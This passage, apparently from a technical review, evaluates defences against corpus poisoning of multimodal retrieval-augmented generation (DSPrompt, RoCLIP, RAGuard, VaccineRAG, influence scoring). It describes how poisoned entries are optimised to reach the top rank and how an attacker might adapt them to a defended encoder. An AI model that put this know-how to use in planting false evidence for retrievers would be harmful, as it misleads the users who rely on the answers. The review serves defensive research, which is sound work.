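It keeps clean embeddings near their original positions while the ranking loss pushes poisoned entries away from the query.

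The inner loop makes new poison at every step, so the encoder can't succeed by memorising a fixed set. An experiment with text suggests that training on a fixed set may achieve little. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) created 7,000 adversarial documents in advance and trained a text retriever to rank them low. The share of attacks that reached first place fell by a relative average of only 7.9%, which would turn 50% into about 46%. The two methods differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of making new poison.

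For each query, DSPrompt's training treats the original encoder's top-ranked entry as clean, whether or not it is relevant. The new encoder therefore learns to repeat some of the old one's mistakes, and if the training data already contained poison, it could learn to keep retrieving it.

### Results on four datasets

The researchers tested three attacks. The first, the class attack, is the version of PoisonedEye that targets a whole class of queries, and the training poison imitates it. The other two, the global attack of Ha and colleagues and the clean-label attack of Liu and colleagues, did not appear in training. RoCLIP is the only other defence in the comparison.

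| Attack | Dataset | Success, no defence | Success, RoCLIP | Success, DSPrompt | Retrieval fidelity, DSPrompt | Answers matching the clean ones, DSPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Places365 | 81.15% | 26.03% | 6.66% | 98.84% | 93.18% |
| Class | ImageNet | 62.67% | 32.30% | 4.40% | 99.23% | 95.40% |
| Global | WebQA | 87.00% | 38.00% | 0.64% | 69.54% | 80.21% |
| Clean-label | InfoSeek | 60.00% | 58.00% | 12.00% | 92.88% | 70.00% |

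DSPrompt reduced attack success on all four datasets, including those with unfamiliar attacks. The InfoSeek result is the least certain because it comes from 50 questions. Attacks succeeded on six of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 24% for the success rate. Poison still ranked first for 18% of these questions, although the paper's text says this rate fell to single digits on all four datasets.

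Inserting more copies didn't help the attacker. On Places365, attack success stayed at about 6.7% whether the attacker inserted one poisoned entry or ten. This is an advantage over voting, which fails once poisoned entries are in the majority.

Retrieval fidelity measures how relevant the returned entries are, as judged by the original encoder. It is the total similarity of the defended system's top three entries divided by that of the undefended system's top three. On WebQA it was only 69.54%, below RoCLIP's 74.70%. (The paper also gives 74.70% for RoCLIP on InfoSeek, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.) The paper describes the measure as relative to a clean setting, which would mean that the defended retriever returned much less relevant entries. If the undefended top three included poisoned entries, however, part of the fall is harmless, because those entries were very similar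 to the question and removing them would lower the score.

The answers also changed more often than the attack succeeded. On WebQA, about 20% of answers differed from those the model gave with unpoisoned evidence, although the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. On InfoSeek, 30% differed and the attack succeeded 12% of the time. Answers were compared by matching text, so some may differ only in wording. Neither measure shows how many answers were correct.

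The average time per query rose from 3.6 to 6.7 seconds, compared with 11.1 seconds for RoCLIP, although the paper elsewhere calls the added time negligible. A few extra vectors per layer can hardly add three seconds, so the test program may have re-embedded documents for each query. An operator could avoid that by embedding the documents once with the new encoder.

The position of the prompts made little difference. In a test with shorter training, attacks succeeded 66% of the time without a defence, 18% with prompts only in the first third of the layers, 12% with prompts only in the last third and 15% with prompts throughout. The success rate was 16% when every layer had the same number of prompts, compared with 15% for the increasing numbers described above.

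### A comparison that favours DSPrompt

RoCLIP was a weak competitor because it was designed for a different problem. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced it to protect CLIP itself from false image-caption pairs in its training data. At regular intervals during training, RoCLIP replaces each picture's caption with the most similar one from a large, changing pool. If an attacker has labelled a deer as a truck, the encoder usually trains on the picture with some other caption. This reduced the success rate of targeted training-data poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5%.

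In the *DSPrompt* tests, RoCLIP's matching step instead reranks entries the retriever has already returned. The tests on Places365 and ImageNet also used a version of PoisonedEye that Zhang and colleagues had designed to get past RoCLIP by making each poisoned picture match its own text. An encoder trained with FARE would have been a more informative comparison, since FARE addresses the same sensitivity to pixel changes.

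### Attackers who know about the training

The paper reports no attack optimised against the encoder with the trained prompts. The RoCLIP-aware attack, which the appendix presents as the hardest test for DSPrompt, is adapted to RoCLIP instead. The poisoned entries followed the original attacks' procedures. On InfoSeek, for example, 300 optimisation steps raised the average similarity between poison and query from 0.78 to 0.97. An attacker who obtained the prompts could run the same optimisation on the defended encoder. Testing this would have taken little extra work, because the inner loop already runs a shorter version of the optimisation.

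Without that test, it is hard to tell how much of the protection comes from training against poison and how much from merely changing the encoder. Universal hubs optimised on one encoder often fail on another, so almost any change to the encoder might have weakened the global attack. Training the prompts on clean entries alone would be a useful control, but the paper's comparisons don't include it.

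Keeping the prompts secret may help the operator either way. But an attacker who can submit test images and see their similarity scores might still improve a poisoned image by trial and error, as M3Att does.

### Entries that are both relevant and false

DSPrompt removes similarity that comes from pixel changes. An entry that is relevant to the question but contains a false detail doesn't need such changes, so it should still rank high. This is an inference from the method, since the paper doesn't test such entries.

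Liang and colleagues' edited photographs would be a good test. They ranked first for 67% to 88% of questions in stores of 30,000 entries, with three retrievers that compare questions directly with pictures. The edits barely change the embedding, so training that lowered an edited photograph's rank would probably lower the original's too, which the anchor is meant to prevent.

It is less clear whether DSPrompt works against dirty-label poison. The copied picture contains no pixel changes to neutralise, but its text may resemble the texts used to train DSPrompt. Many of those repeat the question and tell the model what to answer, so the encoder may have learned to rank such wording low. The paper doesn't measure this effect separately. Ranking such wording low would not help against an edited photograph stored without text.

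The nearest test of training against relevant false entries uses text. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, a different defence from the one by Cheng and colleagues with the same name, had a language model rewrite correct passages. The rewritten versions contained invented facts, contradictions or faulty reasoning. The researchers then trained a retriever to rank each correct passage above its false version by a margin:

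loss = max(0, sim(question, false passage) − sim(question, correct passage) + 0.2)

If the correct passage has a similarity of 0.80 and the false one 0.78, the loss is 0.18. The loss reaches zero only when the encoder scores the correct passage at least 0.2 higher, even if the two differ in only one word. That is difficult unless the encoder has already learned the fact or the false passages share a recognisable style.

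When 10% of the data was poisoned, the training reduced attack success from 10.1% to 7.2%. When 5% was poisoned, attack success was higher with the training (9.1%) than without it (6.1%). Each rate comes from only 33 to 190 questions, so these differences could be due to chance. The results give little reason to think that a retriever can learn to recognise false content in general, even when the same process generates the poison for training and testing.

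### Teaching the generator to judge its evidence

If poison still reaches the generator, training might help the model ignore it. In *VaccineRAG*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) train vision-language models to assess every retrieved item. The model summarises each item, explains whether it helps with the question and labels it helpful or unhelpful. It then draws a conclusion from the helpful items and answers.

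The training data consists of about 10,000 WebQA questions. On average, each has five items, fewer than two of them helpful. The helpfulness labels come from WebQA. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and people checked cases where its judgement differed from the label.

After a short phase of imitating these examples, the model learns by reinforcement. It writes several responses to the same question, and the training program scores each response and makes the better ones more likely. One score rewards the correct format. The other two are

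helpfulness = the share of items that the model labels correctly

conclusion = the share of items that the model cites if it called them helpful and leaves out if it didn't

If the model labels four of five items correctly and then cites exactly those it called helpful, it scores 0.8 for its helpfulness labels and 1 for its conclusion. Ordinary training would combine the scores and apply the total to the whole response, so the labelling mistake would also lower the score for the conclusion. The new method, Partial-GRPO, applies each of these two scores only to the part of the response it measures.

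In the main test, the researchers gave the models all the helpful items for 858 questions, plus up to five unhelpful ones. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the table shows average scores out of 100.

| Model | Untrained, none added | Untrained, five added | Trained, none added | Trained, five added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 46.81 | 37.34 | 58.93 | 55.58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 62.42 | 51.79 | 66.27 | 63.73 |
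| InternVL3 | 62.31 | 54.99 | 64.24 | 60.43 |

Adding five unhelpful items lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by 10.6 points without training and by 2.5 points with it. Training also raised all three models' scores when there were no unhelpful items. The explicit assessments seem to matter, because an earlier method that trained only on final answers lowered InternVL3's score from 62.31 to 49.02 even without unhelpful items.

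When a real retriever chose the items, the effect of training depended on how many it returned. Training raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 39.98 to 47.21 with 15 items, but lowered it from 37.60 to 33.87 with two.

The added items, which the paper calls "harmful", are ordinary WebQA items that don't help with the question, and no attacker designed them. In one example, a user asks whether two instruments have the same number of strings, and an unhelpful item shows a genuine but irrelevant picture of a violin.

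Deliberate poison often answers the question directly. A trained model would probably label a false caption about a singer's earrings as helpful, because the caption seems to give the user the information they want. The conclusion score would then reward the model for citing it, so this training might make targeted poison more effective. The training could help against a universal hub, whose picture is irrelevant to most questions. Sun and colleagues did not test it against either kind of poison.

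### Measuring each item's influence

A system can also look for suspicious evidence without training the generator. The second part of the defence by Kumar and colleagues has the model answer once with all the retrieved passages and once more without each passage in turn. The score for passage i is

influence = (1 − similarity of the two answers) + 0.5 × max(0, fall in uncertainty)

where the fall in uncertainty is how much more confident the model becomes without the passage. The system removes the passage with the highest score and answers again.

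This defence cut the attack success rate to zero in the text tests where the researchers applied it, but the rate was already at most about 10% without a defence. Calculating the scores for five passages takes six model calls. The defence can also miss poisoned passages that agree with one another, since removing one leaves the others to support the same answer.

The same calculation could work with pictures, but the most influential picture isn't necessarily the false one. If a store has only one genuine photograph that answers the question, removing that photograph would also change the answer.
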